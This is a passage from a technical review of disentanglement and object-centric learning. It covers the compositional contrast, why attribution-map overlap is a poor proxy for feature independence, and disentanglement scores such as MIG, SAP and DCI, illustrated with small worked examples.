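A contrast above zero is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the features. If the encoder multiplied both features by 10 and the decoder divided them by 10, every gradient would shrink tenfold and the contrast would fall from 4 to 0.04, although the objects would still share the pixel. To compare trained image models, Brady and colleagues divided each norm by the pixel's average over all slots. They then gave more weight to pixels with large gradients, so that a black background would count less than the objects.

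### What a contrast of zero guarantees

The theorem makes these assumptions about the images and the model:

- The objects determine the image and the image determines the objects, through smooth functions in both directions.
- Each pixel depends on at most one object.
- No object can be split into two sets of pixels that share no information.
- Every combination of object properties is possible, though some may be much more common than others.
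- The model reconstructs every image perfectly, has a compositional decoder, and has exactly as many latent features as the objects have properties.

Each slot is therefore an invertible function of one object's properties, and each object has its own slot. The order of the slots is arbitrary.

The assumption that objects cannot be split rules out slots that contain two objects. Brady and colleagues express this assumption using the rank of the matrix of derivatives, which counts the independent ways a set of pixels can change. In the example without a shared pixel, pixels 1 and 2 both depend on z₁. Each has rank 1, and their joint rank is also 1, so they belong to one object. If a slot held two numbers that each controlled its own pixel, the joint rank would be 2, the sum of the separate ranks, and the slot would in effect describe two objects.

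The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one slot generated pixels from two different objects. If that slot held everything needed to draw those pixels, the model would have too few features left to reconstruct the rest of the scene. If some of that information were in another slot, a pixel would depend on two slots, and the decoder would not be compositional.

The theorem does not require the objects to be statistically independent. Brady and colleagues note that a coffee cup makes a table more likely to be in the picture, but that the two are still separate objects. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply here, because the theorem restricts how objects produce pixels.

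### Does a low contrast go with recovered objects?

Brady and colleagues first tested this on artificial data that met their assumptions. A random network turned each true slot of three numbers into 20 outputs, and no output depended on more than one slot. They trained 180 models on scenes with two, three or five slots, varying the weight of the contrast in the training objective. To score a model, they measured how well each of its slots predicted the matching object (as R², where 1 is a perfect prediction) and subtracted the R² for the other object it predicted best. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, while models with high contrast scored lower. The pattern was similar when the objects were statistically dependent. For those scenes, the score left out the subtraction, because dependent objects help to predict each other even in a perfect model.

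They also trained three existing object-based models (MONet, Slot Attention and an additive autoencoder) on images of two to four coloured shapes. The contrast fell during training in all three, although none used it as an objective. Runs with a lower contrast and a lower reconstruction error tended to recover the objects better. These results come from one simple dataset and do not establish how low the contrast must be in practice.

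Later work on *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar objects, uses the contrast to monitor training. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, consider the contrast too computationally demanding to optimise in larger models. They trained an autoencoder on images of two shapes, leaving out many combinations of properties, and found that the contrast fell during training even though they did not optimise it.

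Their theorem shows that, to handle new combinations of objects, a compositional decoder must also draw each slot separately and add up the results, and the encoder must correctly encode images that the decoder makes from recombined slots. In their tests of Slot Attention, the slots predicted the objects with an R² of 0.99 on familiar combinations but 0.81 on new ones. With an additive decoder, a fixed starting point for the encoder, and training on recombined slots, the R² on new combinations rose to 0.94.

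### Occlusion, shadows and reflections

Real scenes often break the rule of one object per pixel. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel can depend on several objects if it shows a translucent or reflective surface, or if it lies on the border where one object hides part of another. Shadows have the same effect. Wiedemer and colleagues left out images with occlusion so that their data would satisfy the assumption.

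Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relax the rule by letting slots affect the same pixel, provided that parts of different objects interact more simply than parts of the same object. The interaction in the example's shared pixel, z₁ + 4z₂, is simple because changing z₂ does not alter how strongly the pixel responds to z₁. It would if the pixel's value were z₁z₂.

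They also replaced the contrast with a penalty that takes less computation. Their decoder combines information from the slots at each pixel using *attention weights* that add up to 1, and the penalty multiplies the weights for every pair of slots. A pixel with weights (1, 0) adds nothing to the penalty, and one with (0.5, 0.5) adds 0.25.

The table shows their results on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with two to six objects that cast shadows and reflect one another. The grouping score assigns each pixel to the slot with the largest gradient and compares the resulting groups with the true objects. The separation score is the average share of a pixel's gradient that comes from its strongest slot. Both scores are percentages. The capacity penalty is the Kullback–Leibler term of a VAE.

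| Model | Grouping | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention with a decoder that draws slots separately | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Transformer, no penalty | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, overlap penalty only | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, capacity penalty only | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The Transformer with both penalties reproduced the reflections, but the model with the best separation did not, so the least overlap is not the best result in scenes like these. Both scores were lower with the overlap penalty alone than with no penalty, though the grouping score varied widely between runs. Most of the improvement came from limiting capacity, which fits the theorem's requirement that the model have no spare features.

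*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) proves a result under another relaxed condition. The sets of pixels that two features affect may overlap, as long as neither set contains the other. For example, {1, 2} and {2, 3} meet this condition, but {1, 2} and {2} do not. The condition permits partial occlusion, shadows and reflections, but the proof needs further assumptions, including that the learned decoder has no more non-zero derivatives than the true process that generates the images.

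### Factors inside one slot

Even a perfect contrast of zero does not show how a slot represents its object's properties. Suppose a slot holds size and colour, and a pixel's gradient with respect to them is (3, 4), with norm 5. If we replace the two features with (size + colour)/√2 and (size − colour)/√2, the gradient becomes (7/√2, −1/√2), and its norm is still 5. The contrast is the same, although each feature now mixes size and colour.

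Giving size and colour separate slots would not solve this, because both affect the pixels of the same object. The contrast would be above zero even if each feature captured its factor perfectly. Brady and colleagues leave individual properties to future work and expect them to require a different condition.

### Overlap in the encoder and in the decoder

The contrast measures *decoder overlap*, or whether changing two features changes the same pixels. Attribution maps of an encoder, including those used in the variance score, measure *encoder overlap*, or whether the encoder computes two features from the same pixels. Two features can have either kind of overlap without the other.

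In the example without a shared pixel, the image is (2z₁, z₁, 3z₂). An encoder can recover z₁ from x₂ and z₂ from x₃/3, using separate pixels. But x₁ − 2x₂ is zero in every image this decoder can produce, so a second encoder can recover z₂ from x₃/3 + 5(x₁ − 2x₂) instead. The gradient of this formula is (5, −10, 1/3), which is largest in magnitude at x₂, the pixel used to recover z₁. The two encoders give identical features for every image the decoder can produce, but only the second has overlapping attribution maps.

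The reverse is also possible. If the image is (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂), an encoder can read z₁ from the first pixel and z₂ from the second. The encoder's attribution maps do not overlap, but both features affect the third pixel, so the contrast is 1.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that, when objects may interact, the derivatives of a correct encoder at a given image can form almost any matrix if the number of pixels is at least the cube of the number of latent features. For ten features, 1,000 pixels are enough, which is fewer than in a 32-by-32 image. If objects never share a pixel, a correct encoder that uses separate pixels for each slot exists, but nobody knows in advance which pixels those are. The theorem about the contrast therefore gives no reason to expect separate attribution maps in an encoder, even when its features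 are perfectly disentangled.

An encoder's task may still be easier when features occupy separate pixels. The 2025 paper tested encoders on computer-generated pictures of animals. Without large-scale pretraining, the encoders labelled 96% to 100% of images correctly when the pictures showed new pairs of animals that never hid one another, but accuracy was below 8% for new combinations of animals and backgrounds. The two tests also differ in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of sharing pixels.

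Measuring decoder overlap can also miss entanglement. In the 2023 experiments with coloured shapes, each slot had 16 features, more than an object needed. Slots in all three kinds of model also contained information about a second object, and the amount was only weakly related to the contrast. Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder ignores this extra information. If so, changing it leaves the picture unchanged, and no measure based on the decoder's output can detect it.

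### Penalising overlap in image generation

Text-to-image models sometimes leave out an object or merge two objects into one, so a prompt for a cat and a dog might produce a single hybrid animal. Their *cross-attention maps* give the weight of each prompt word at each location in the image. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2024) compares three possible causes of missing objects: weak attention, widely spread attention, and overlap between the maps of different objects. It identifies overlap as the most important.

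Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rectify Then Diffuse*, reduce this overlap before generation begins. They rescale each object's map to the range from 0 to 1 and compute a soft version of IoU:

$$O_{ij}=\frac{\sum_p M_i(p)M_j(p)}{\sum_p M_i(p)+\sum_p M_j(p)-\sum_p M_i(p)M_j(p)} .$$

For the maps (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), the formula gives 0.25/2.75, or about 0.09. It needs no threshold and has a usable gradient. However, two maps score the maximum of 1 only if they are identical and contain only zeros and ones. The map (1, 0.5, 0) compared with itself scores 0.71. Zhu and colleagues average the overlap over all pairs of objects, adjust the initial random noise once to reduce this average, and then generate the image as usual.

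On a benchmark of 276 prompts, the average overlap early in generation was 0.21, down from 0.29 for the unmodified model, SDXL. A model that answers questions about pictures scored how well the images matched their prompts. The score rose from 0.49 to 0.75 for pairs of objects and from 0.70 to 0.81 for pairs of animals, but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for an animal with an object. Across methods, too, less overlap did not always go with better matches. Among rival methods, CO3 had less overlap than ToMe (0.24 against 0.26) but scored lower on pairs of objects (0.51 against 0.64).

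The penalty suits prompts whose objects belong in different places. Zhu and colleagues say it does not yet model holding, wearing or occlusion. In a picture of a cat wearing a jumper, for example, the maps for the cat and the jumper should overlap.

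## Independent features that depend on the same part of the input

Two properties of one object in a picture usually share the same pixels, so features that capture them perfectly can have overlapping attribution maps even when the features are statistically independent. This is possible because an attribution map describes how an encoder computes a feature from one input, while independence is a property of a whole distribution of inputs.

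### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, and their values depend on two factors, a and b:

$$x_1 = a + b, \qquad x_2 = a - b .$$

Each factor is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. An encoder can recover both exactly with the features

$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = a, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} = b .$$

These features are perfectly disentangled and independent. Their gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so their absolute attribution maps are identical. The absolute maps have a cosine similarity and an IoU of 1, the maximum overlap.

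If we keep the encoder but change the data so that a and b are always equal, the features become completely dependent, and their mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The image (2, 0), which arises when both factors are 1, occurs in both datasets. Its two maps are the same in both, because the gradients depend only on the encoder. We therefore can't tell from these maps which dataset the image came from, or whether the features are independent.

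The example also shows that an encoder can be more entangled even though its maps overlap less. An encoder that copies the pixels has features x₁ and x₂. Their maps, (1, 0) and (0, 1), do not overlap, but each feature mixes a and b, so ranking the two encoders by least overlap would favor the entangled one.

Matthes and colleagues describe a condition under which sparse connections do identify the true factors. If each factor is a single number and shares less than half of its pixels with the others, any mixtures of the factors have more connections to pixels in total than the factors themselves. The condition fails in the two-pixel example because the factors share all their pixels. There, a and b each affect both pixels, which makes four connections, while the mixtures a + b and a − b have only two in total.

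### Why keeping the sign does not help

Taking absolute values removes the signs that distinguish the two maps. The signed gradients (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are orthogonal, because their dot product is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. This suggests testing whether features have orthogonal gradients instead of non-overlapping ones.

A small change to the image defeats it. Let

$$x_1 = a + b, \qquad x_2 = a + 2b .$$

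The perfect features are now 2x₁ − x₂ = a and x₂ − x₁ = b. Their gradients are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a dot product of −3. The cosine similarity is −0.95, or 0.95 if the signs are dropped, so the gradients are far from orthogonal either way, even though the features are as independent as before.

The two examples differ in how the factors affect the pixels. In the first, raising a by 1 changes the image by (1, 1) and raising b by 1 changes it by the orthogonal vector (1, −1). In the second, the changes are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are not orthogonal. When there are as many pixels as factors and everything is linear, the perfect features have orthogonal gradients only if the factors have orthogonal effects. Whether they do depends on the data, not on the encoder.

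Orthogonality is also not enough to identify the factors when it holds. In both examples, the pixel-copying features x₁ and x₂ have orthogonal gradients but mix the factors. Matthes and colleagues note that some theories of disentanglement assume orthogonal effects, but that this assumption alone does not determine the factors. Even if the process that produces the images also preserves distances locally, one can recover the factors only up to a linear mixture and a shift, unless one also assumes something about their distribution.

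### Pixels that serve only to cancel something out

An encoder may need a pixel that is unaffected by the factor it is recovering. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is a signal and d is a disturbance. Only the first pixel contains s, but an encoder must compute x₁ − x₂ to recover s exactly, and the gradient of that difference is (1, −1). A feature that follows d needs only x₂, so the two features' attribution maps overlap at the second pixel.

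Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. A feature for disease risk and a feature for age would then both depend on the age entry, although risk and age are independent. The paper lists gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP among the methods that give suppressors a non-zero score.

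Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model's weights requires knowing how its inputs are distributed. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, the weights 1 and −1 would mean that each pixel contributed its own information. In the example with the disturbance, the same weights mean that subtracting one pixel removes the disturbance from the other.

For linear encoders there is a correction that uses the distribution. It replaces the weights W with

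$$A = \Sigma_X W\, \Sigma_S^{-1},$$

where Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the pixels and Σ_S that of the features. When the features are uncorrelated, each column of A is proportional to the covariance between one feature and every pixel. If s and d are independent with variance 1, the corrected map for s is (1, 0) and the one for d is (1, 1).

The second pixel has disappeared from the map for s, as it should. But the maps still overlap, now at the first pixel, which both s and d affect. The correction replaces the pixels the encoder uses with the pixels each factor affects, so the overlap between corrected maps is close to decoder overlap rather than encoder overlap. In the original example, with x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b, the corrected maps are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which overlap as completely as the uncorrected ones.

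Gjølbye and colleagues extend the correction to non-linear models. They approximate the model near one input by a linear function, then measure how the inputs in that neighbourhood vary with the function's output. In a test with three inputs, the third contained only a disturbance. The gradient and two other common methods gave it substantial importance, while the corrected method gave it almost none. The correction removes one source of misleading overlap, but not the overlap between two factors that really affect the same pixel.

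### Separate pixels, dependent features

The opposite error occurs when pixels nearly duplicate each other. Suppose x₁ = a and x₂ = a + 0.1e, where a and e are independent standard normal variables. If one feature copies the first pixel and another copies the second, their maps do not overlap, but the features have a correlation of 0.995 and mutual information of 3.3 bits. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly this similar. Some properties of faces, such as grey hair and wrinkles, also appear in different places but are dependent, because both become more common with age.

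Even the lack of overlap here depends on the attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that if x₂ = x₁, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, yet many methods evaluate the model on such images to measure each pixel's contribution. A method that stays within the input distribution would instead account for what one pixel's value implies about the other's.

*Shapley values*, for example, are computed by revealing the pixels one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected value of the feature, and averaging over all possible orders. Take the feature z = x₁ and suppose the pixels have mean zero. If hidden pixels are set to zero, x₁ gets all the credit and the map is (x₁, 0). If the method instead uses the expected value given the revealed pixel, the first pixel revealed determines z and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each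 pixel gets half the credit, and the map is (x₁/2, x₁/2). The feature z = x₂ has the same map under this rule. Changing the rule therefore takes the overlap between the two features' maps from none to complete, with the same encoder and data.

The table arranges the examples by the independence of the features and the overlap of their gradient maps. The factors a, b and e are independent standard normal variables throughout.

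| | Maps overlap completely | Maps do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent features** | Pixels a + b and a − b; features (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 | Pixels a and b; features x₁ and x₂ |
| **Dependent features** | Pixels a + b and a − b; features (x₁ + x₂)/2 and x₁ + x₂ | Pixels a and a + 0.1e; features x₁ and x₂ |

Overlap correctly indicates whether features are independent only in the top right and bottom left cells. A pair in the top right cell can still be entangled. For example, if the pixels are a + b and a − b, the features x₁ and x₂ each mix both factors, but they have separate maps and are independent, like the sums and differences of normal factors described earlier.

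### Does a higher β separate the maps?

Crabbé and van der Schaar looked for the effect in trained networks. If disentangled features had separate maps, a training method that encourages disentanglement should make the maps more separate. They trained β-VAEs and TC-VAEs on MNIST and dSprites. In a TC-VAE, β weights a penalty on *total correlation*, which is the divergence between the joint distribution of the features and the product of their separate distributions. It is zero only if the features are independent. The models had three latent features for MNIST and six for dSprites. They trained 20 models of each kind at each of β = 1, 5 and 10, for a total of 120 models per dataset.

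For each feature, they computed Gradient SHAP maps of the test images, using a black baseline. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the maps of every two features, pooling all pixels of all test images, and averaged over the pairs to get one measure of overlap per model. They compared this overlap with β using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the overlap always rises with β and −1 if it always falls.

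On MNIST, the rank correlation between β and the similarity of the maps was −0.15, so the maps became slightly less similar as β rose. If the calculation includes all 120 models, a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in ten. On dSprites, the rank correlation was 0.43, so the maps became more similar. The dSprites model with the lowest correlation between its maps was a TC-VAE with β = 1, the weakest setting.

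Individual maps were also hard to interpret. One feature of the selected dSprites model depended on the interior of a square in one image and only on the edges of a square in another. The maps of several features often marked the same part of an image.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the dSprites result by noting that a shape's position and size are both visible at its edges. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-pixel example. If a shape has horizontal centre a and half-width b, its right edge is at a + b and its left edge is at a − b. The centre is half the sum of the edge positions and the half-width is half their difference, so computing either one requires both edges.

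A second measurement gave a different picture. For each pixel, Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated what share of the total absolute attribution belonged to each feature, and took the entropy of these shares:

$$S = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

The entropy is zero if only one feature depends on the pixel. If all features depend on it equally, the entropy is at its maximum, which is about 1.1 for three features and 1.8 for six. The average entropy fell as β rose, with a rank correlation of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites.

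The two findings are compatible because the entropy depends on the scale of a map and Pearson correlation does not. If two features have the same map, their shares are 0.5 each and the entropy is 0.69. If the values in one map are divided by nine, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33, but the correlation remains 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar give a nearly inactive feature in one of their dSprites models as an example. Some of the fall in entropy may therefore come from features that a high β has weakened or switched off. They also report that the entropies stayed fairly close to the maximum, so several features were active at a typical pixel.

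### What the experiment can and cannot support

The main weakness is that Crabbé and van der Schaar assume models with a higher β are more disentangled. They did not check this against the true factors, although dSprites includes them. A higher β does not reliably improve disentanglement. In the dSprites experiments in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), the best β-VAE had a β of 4. Crabbé and van der Schaar's test included models with β = 5 and β = 10, both higher than that.

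If the dSprites models with β = 10 were more entangled than those with β = 1, their more similar maps would be evidence *for* overlap as a proxy. The experiment shows that raising β does not separate the maps, but it does not settle whether overlap and disentanglement are related among trained models. The argument about edges is stronger because it follows from how the images are drawn and does not depend on any assumption about β.

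The choice of baseline and the use of signed scores also affect the result. With a black baseline, Gradient SHAP confines every dSprites map to the white shape, as activation times gradient does. Because the correlation keeps the signs of the scores, it can be zero or negative even when features use the same pixels. With a baseline of zero and independent factors of mean zero and equal variance, the pooled correlation between the perfect features' maps is 0 in the first two-pixel example and −0.94 in the second, where x₂ = a + 2b. Crabbé and van der Schaar interpret a low correlation as a sign that features depend on distinct parts of the image, but in both examples the features use exactly the same pixels.

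### Evidence that penalising overlap can help

Liu and colleagues obtained a result that favours the proxy. They started from FactorVAE, another VAE that penalises total correlation, and added a penalty on the overlap of two features' maps, A and B:

$$L_{AD} = \frac{2\sum_p \min(A(p), B(p))}{\sum_p \left(A(p) + B(p)\right)} .$$

The maps come from a version of Grad-CAM applied to the last convolutional layer of the encoder. The penalty is 0 for maps that don't overlap and 1 for identical maps. For the maps (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), it is 2 × 0.5/3, or about 0.33. The penalty always equals 1 minus the separation d that Lang and colleagues later used for traversal profiles.

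On dSprites, the best model trained with the penalty scored about 0.90 on a disentanglement metric that uses the true factors. The best ordinary FactorVAE scored about 0.82 with a similar reconstruction error, and the best β-VAE scored 0.73. In the example maps, the two most responsive features marked overlapping areas in the ordinary model and, as intended, different areas in the model trained with the penalty.

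These figures are the best results for each method, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would remain when averaged over many runs. They also concern a training penalty, which can be useful without being a good measure. The penalty may help by discouraging duplicates. Two features that both follow horizontal position have nearly identical maps, and penalizing that overlap may push one of them to follow something else. The penalty also applies to a position feature and a size feature that legitimately share the edges, but if duplicates are common during training, it may still do more good than harm. Liu and colleagues do not report whether models with less overlap are generally more disentangled, which would have to be true for overlap to serve as a measure.

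Matthes and colleagues tested a related penalty, the compositional contrast, on artificial data in which they controlled how many outputs the factors shared. It worked reliably when the factors shared few outputs, but training ended in a poor solution more often as they shared more.

### Are such coincidences rare?

In defending their variance score, Bertolini and colleagues concede that independent concepts may "happen to overlap in the given sample". They argue that high-level concepts should account for most of the input space, and that the features of a good representation should together cover a large portion of it. On this view, coincidental overlaps are a minority and have little effect on a score averaged over the whole image and over many images.

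Averaging IoU over many photographs works when the features depend on separate objects. Suppose one feature responds to a cat and another to a dog, and their attribution maps overlap completely in 5 out of 100 photographs and don't overlap in the other 95. The average IoU is 0.05, which correctly suggests that the features depend on different things. More photographs make the estimate more precise.

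Averaging attribution maps over many images doesn't remove the overlap when both factors belong to the same object, because the overlap then doesn't depend on which images are sampled. In dSprites, the features for position and size both depend on the shape's edges in every image, so the overlap remains after averaging over all 737,280 images. In the two-pixel example, both features are linear, so their gradients are the same for every image, and the average over a million images equals the value for one.

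Averaging the maps over images before comparing them makes this problem worse. The shapes in dSprites appear all over the image, so the average map of almost any feature is a broad blur in the middle. Two features can therefore have similar average maps even if they depend on different parts of the shape in each image.

Coverage does not support the argument either, because a set of features can cover the whole image even when all their maps are identical. The high entropies in Crabbé and van der Schaar's models also suggest that features usually share pixels, at least in VAEs trained on simple images. But those models may not have been well disentangled, so we cannot tell from the entropies alone how many pixels a perfect encoder's features would share.

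### Comparing images that differ in one factor

Separating the factors requires images chosen for that purpose, because more images of the same kind do not help. The simplest design uses pairs of images that differ in a single factor, such as the same shape at two positions, or at two sizes in the same position. One image in each pair can serve as the baseline for the other.

Integrated gradients are well suited to this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines them as the gradient averaged along the straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. It proves that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images, a property called *completeness*. So if only factor a differs within a pair, the scores of a perfect feature for b must sum to zero, however large they are at individual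 pixels.

The table applies this to the image with x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b.

| Feature | Scores when a rises by 1 | Sum | Scores when b rises by 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| (x₁ − x₂)/2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The sums show that each perfect feature responds to only one factor, while each pixel-copying feature responds to both. The absolute maps are still misleading because they are identical for the perfect features and separate for the pixel-copying ones.

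The scores in a pair's attribution map sum to the change in the feature's value between the two images. Running the encoder on both images and subtracting gives the same number, so the map is not needed to decide whether a feature follows one factor. The map can still show which parts of the image the feature depends on, and using pairs makes this more precise because pixels that are the same in both images get a score of zero.

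A white bar covers pixels 4 to 7 in a row of ten. Moving it one pixel to the right turns pixel 4 black and pixel 8 white. Widening it by one pixel on each side instead turns pixels 3 and 8 white. A position feature can have non-zero scores only at pixels 4 and 8 for the first change, and a size feature only at pixels 3 and 8 for the second. The two maps share one pixel out of three, so they overlap even when the input pairs are well chosen. If the size feature counts white pixels, its scores for the move are −1 at pixel 4 and +1 at pixel 8. These sum to zero, so the feature's value does not change even though its map marks both ends of the bar.

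Each factor needs more than one pair, because a feature's effect can depend on the values of the other factors. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) separates two requirements. A feature is *consistent* for object colour if a given value always produces the same colour, whatever the values of the other factors. It is *restricted* to object colour if changing it alters nothing else. The paper scores 12,800 trained models on both and finds some that meet only one. In one model of coloured three-dimensional shapes, a feature always set the same colours but also changed the type of object. In another, a feature changed only the colour, but which colour it produced depended on the other factors, a problem that a test on a single scene would have missed.

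A program that draws images can easily produce suitable pairs, but they are hard to find otherwise. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) addresses this problem for medical images, where the ideal baseline is an image of the same patient without the disease. With that baseline, integrated gradients mark only the diseased parts. Because no such image is available for real patients, the paper approximates it with generative models and shows that a closer approximation gives a tighter bound on the error in the map.

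Generated pairs could serve the same purpose for latent features, but using them could be circular. When a VAE produces the second image by changing one of its latent features, the two images differ in a single factor only if that feature was already disentangled.

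## Scores that compare features with known factors

A researcher who knows the true factor values can compare them directly with a feature's values to find out what the feature follows, without using attribution maps. More than a dozen scores do this, most of them from 2017 to 2020. They are the closest thing to a reference standard for the label-free proxies, but they do not all measure the same property.

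### From a table to a single number

Most of these scores follow the same procedure. The researcher runs several thousand images through the encoder and builds a table with a row for each feature and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how strongly that feature and factor are related, for example by their mutual information. A formula then reduces the table to a single number, usually between 0 and 1. Locatello and colleagues treat the table and the formula as separate choices, because one can combine any table with any formula, and both affect the result.

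The formulas test for the three properties that Carbonneau and colleagues distinguish. For a modular encoder (one factor per feature), each row of the table has only one large entry, and for a compact one (one feature per factor), each column does. The table alone cannot show explicitness, because two features may together reveal a factor that neither reveals alone.

Two small encoders show how the scores differ. All their factors are independent and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The *copying encoder* has two factors and three features, and its third feature duplicates the first. It is modular and explicit but not compact. The *merging encoder* has three factors and two features, and its first feature encodes two factors as 2v₁ + v₂. Each of that feature's four possible values identifies both factors, so this encoder is compact and explicit but not modular. The table gives the mutual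 information in bits.

| Encoder | Feature | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | z₁ = v₁ | 1 | 0 | – |
| Copying | z₂ = v₂ | 0 | 1 | – |
| Copying | z₃ = v₁ | 1 | 0 | – |
| Merging | z₁ = 2v₁ + v₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Merging | z₂ = v₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### MIG and SAP

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the *mutual information gap*, or MIG. As *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) sets out the steps, one fills the table with mutual information, subtracts the second-highest entry in each factor's column from the highest, divides by the factor's entropy and averages over the factors:

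$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{a};v_k)-I(z_{b};v_k)}{H(v_k)} .$$

Here K is the number of factors, and z_a and z_b are the features that carry the most and second-most information about factor v_k. The entropy H(v_k) is the uncertainty about the factor before we observe any feature. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If the best feature gives 4 of those bits and the second-best gives 1, the gap for this factor is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

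Chen and colleagues use a gap instead of the highest entry alone because the highest entry can be large in two undesirable cases. In one, several features each carry a fair amount of information about several factors, as happens when an encoder rotates the factors. In the other, several features carry the same information.

The copying encoder duplicates information about v₁. Its gap is 0 for v₁, because two features determine that factor equally well, and 1 for v₂, so its MIG is 0.5. The merging encoder gets a perfect MIG of 1, because one feature determines both factors and the other has no information about either. MIG does not penalize a feature for determining more than one factor. Merging also happens in trained models. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on disentangling features of sequences, reports that a large β can gather the information about all factors in one feature, and that MIG then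 becomes large. Its experiments exclude such models.

MIG also depends on how one estimates mutual information. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 images and sort each feature's values into 20 bins. They use the mean μ from a VAE's encoder as the feature, whereas Chen and colleagues use the distribution from which the model samples the feature's value. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes both versions and finds that the noise from sampling lowers the MIG.

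*SAP*, short for separated attribute predictability, uses the same gap but fills the table with predictions. For every pair of feature and factor, one fits a model that predicts the factor from that feature alone. The entry S is the R² of a linear regression if the factor is continuous, or the accuracy of a classifier if it is a category. The score is

$$\mathrm{SAP}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(S_{ak}-S_{bk}\right),$$

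where a and b are again the best and second-best features for factor k. Calculated with R², the copying encoder scores 0.5. The merging encoder scores 0.67. Its first feature determines both v₁ and v₂, but a straight line explains only 80% of the variance of v₁ and 20% of that of v₂.

When SAP is computed from raw accuracy, even a perfect encoder scores below 1. An unrelated feature still predicts a balanced binary factor correctly half the time, so the accuracy gap between the two best features cannot exceed 0.5 for that factor. In *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) measured a SAP of only 0.88 for an encoder they had built to be modular, compact and explicit.

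### The modularity score

Ridgeway and Mozer proposed a score in 2018 that uses the same table of mutual information as MIG but reads it by row. For feature i, let v_* be the factor about which it carries the most information. The feature's score is

$$m_i = 1-\frac{\sum_{k\neq *} I(z_i;v_k)^2}{(K-1)\,I(z_i;v_*)^2},$$

and the encoder's score is the average over features. A score of 1 means that every feature carries information about one factor only. The copying encoder meets that requirement. In the merging encoder, the first feature scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the average is 0.75.

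Squaring makes the score lenient. With two factors, a feature that carries 1 bit about one and 0.1 bits about the other scores 0.99. Dividing by the largest entry also hides how much information the feature carries. Estimation error might make a feature of pure noise appear to carry 0.002 bits about one factor and 0.001 about the other, and it would still score 0.75. Carbonneau and colleagues found the score too optimistic for this reason in most of their experiments.

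### The three DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams also argued in 2018 for measuring the properties separately. Their framework, *DCI*, is named after its three scores: disentanglement (modularity), completeness (compactness) and informativeness (explicitness). A paper that reports only "DCI disentanglement" therefore reports just modularity.

The scores come from a model trained to predict each factor from all the features together. The original choices were *lasso*, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, and a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees. The trained model gives an importance R_ik for each feature i and factor k. For lasso, this is the absolute value of the weight. For a random forest, it reflects how much splitting the data on that feature improves the trees' predictions. The importances for each factor are scaled to add up to 1.

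Disentanglement starts from row i of the table, scaled so that its entries also add up to 1, which gives shares P_ik. It then uses the entropy of those shares:

$$D_i = 1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik},\qquad D=\sum_i \rho_i D_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_{ik}.$$

D_i is 1 if the feature matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The weight ρ_i prevents features that the predictor doesn't use from affecting the average. D_i drops quickly from 1 as a feature's importance spreads to other factors. With two factors, a feature whose importance is split 90% to 10% scores only 0.53.

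Completeness applies the same idea to columns. With N features,

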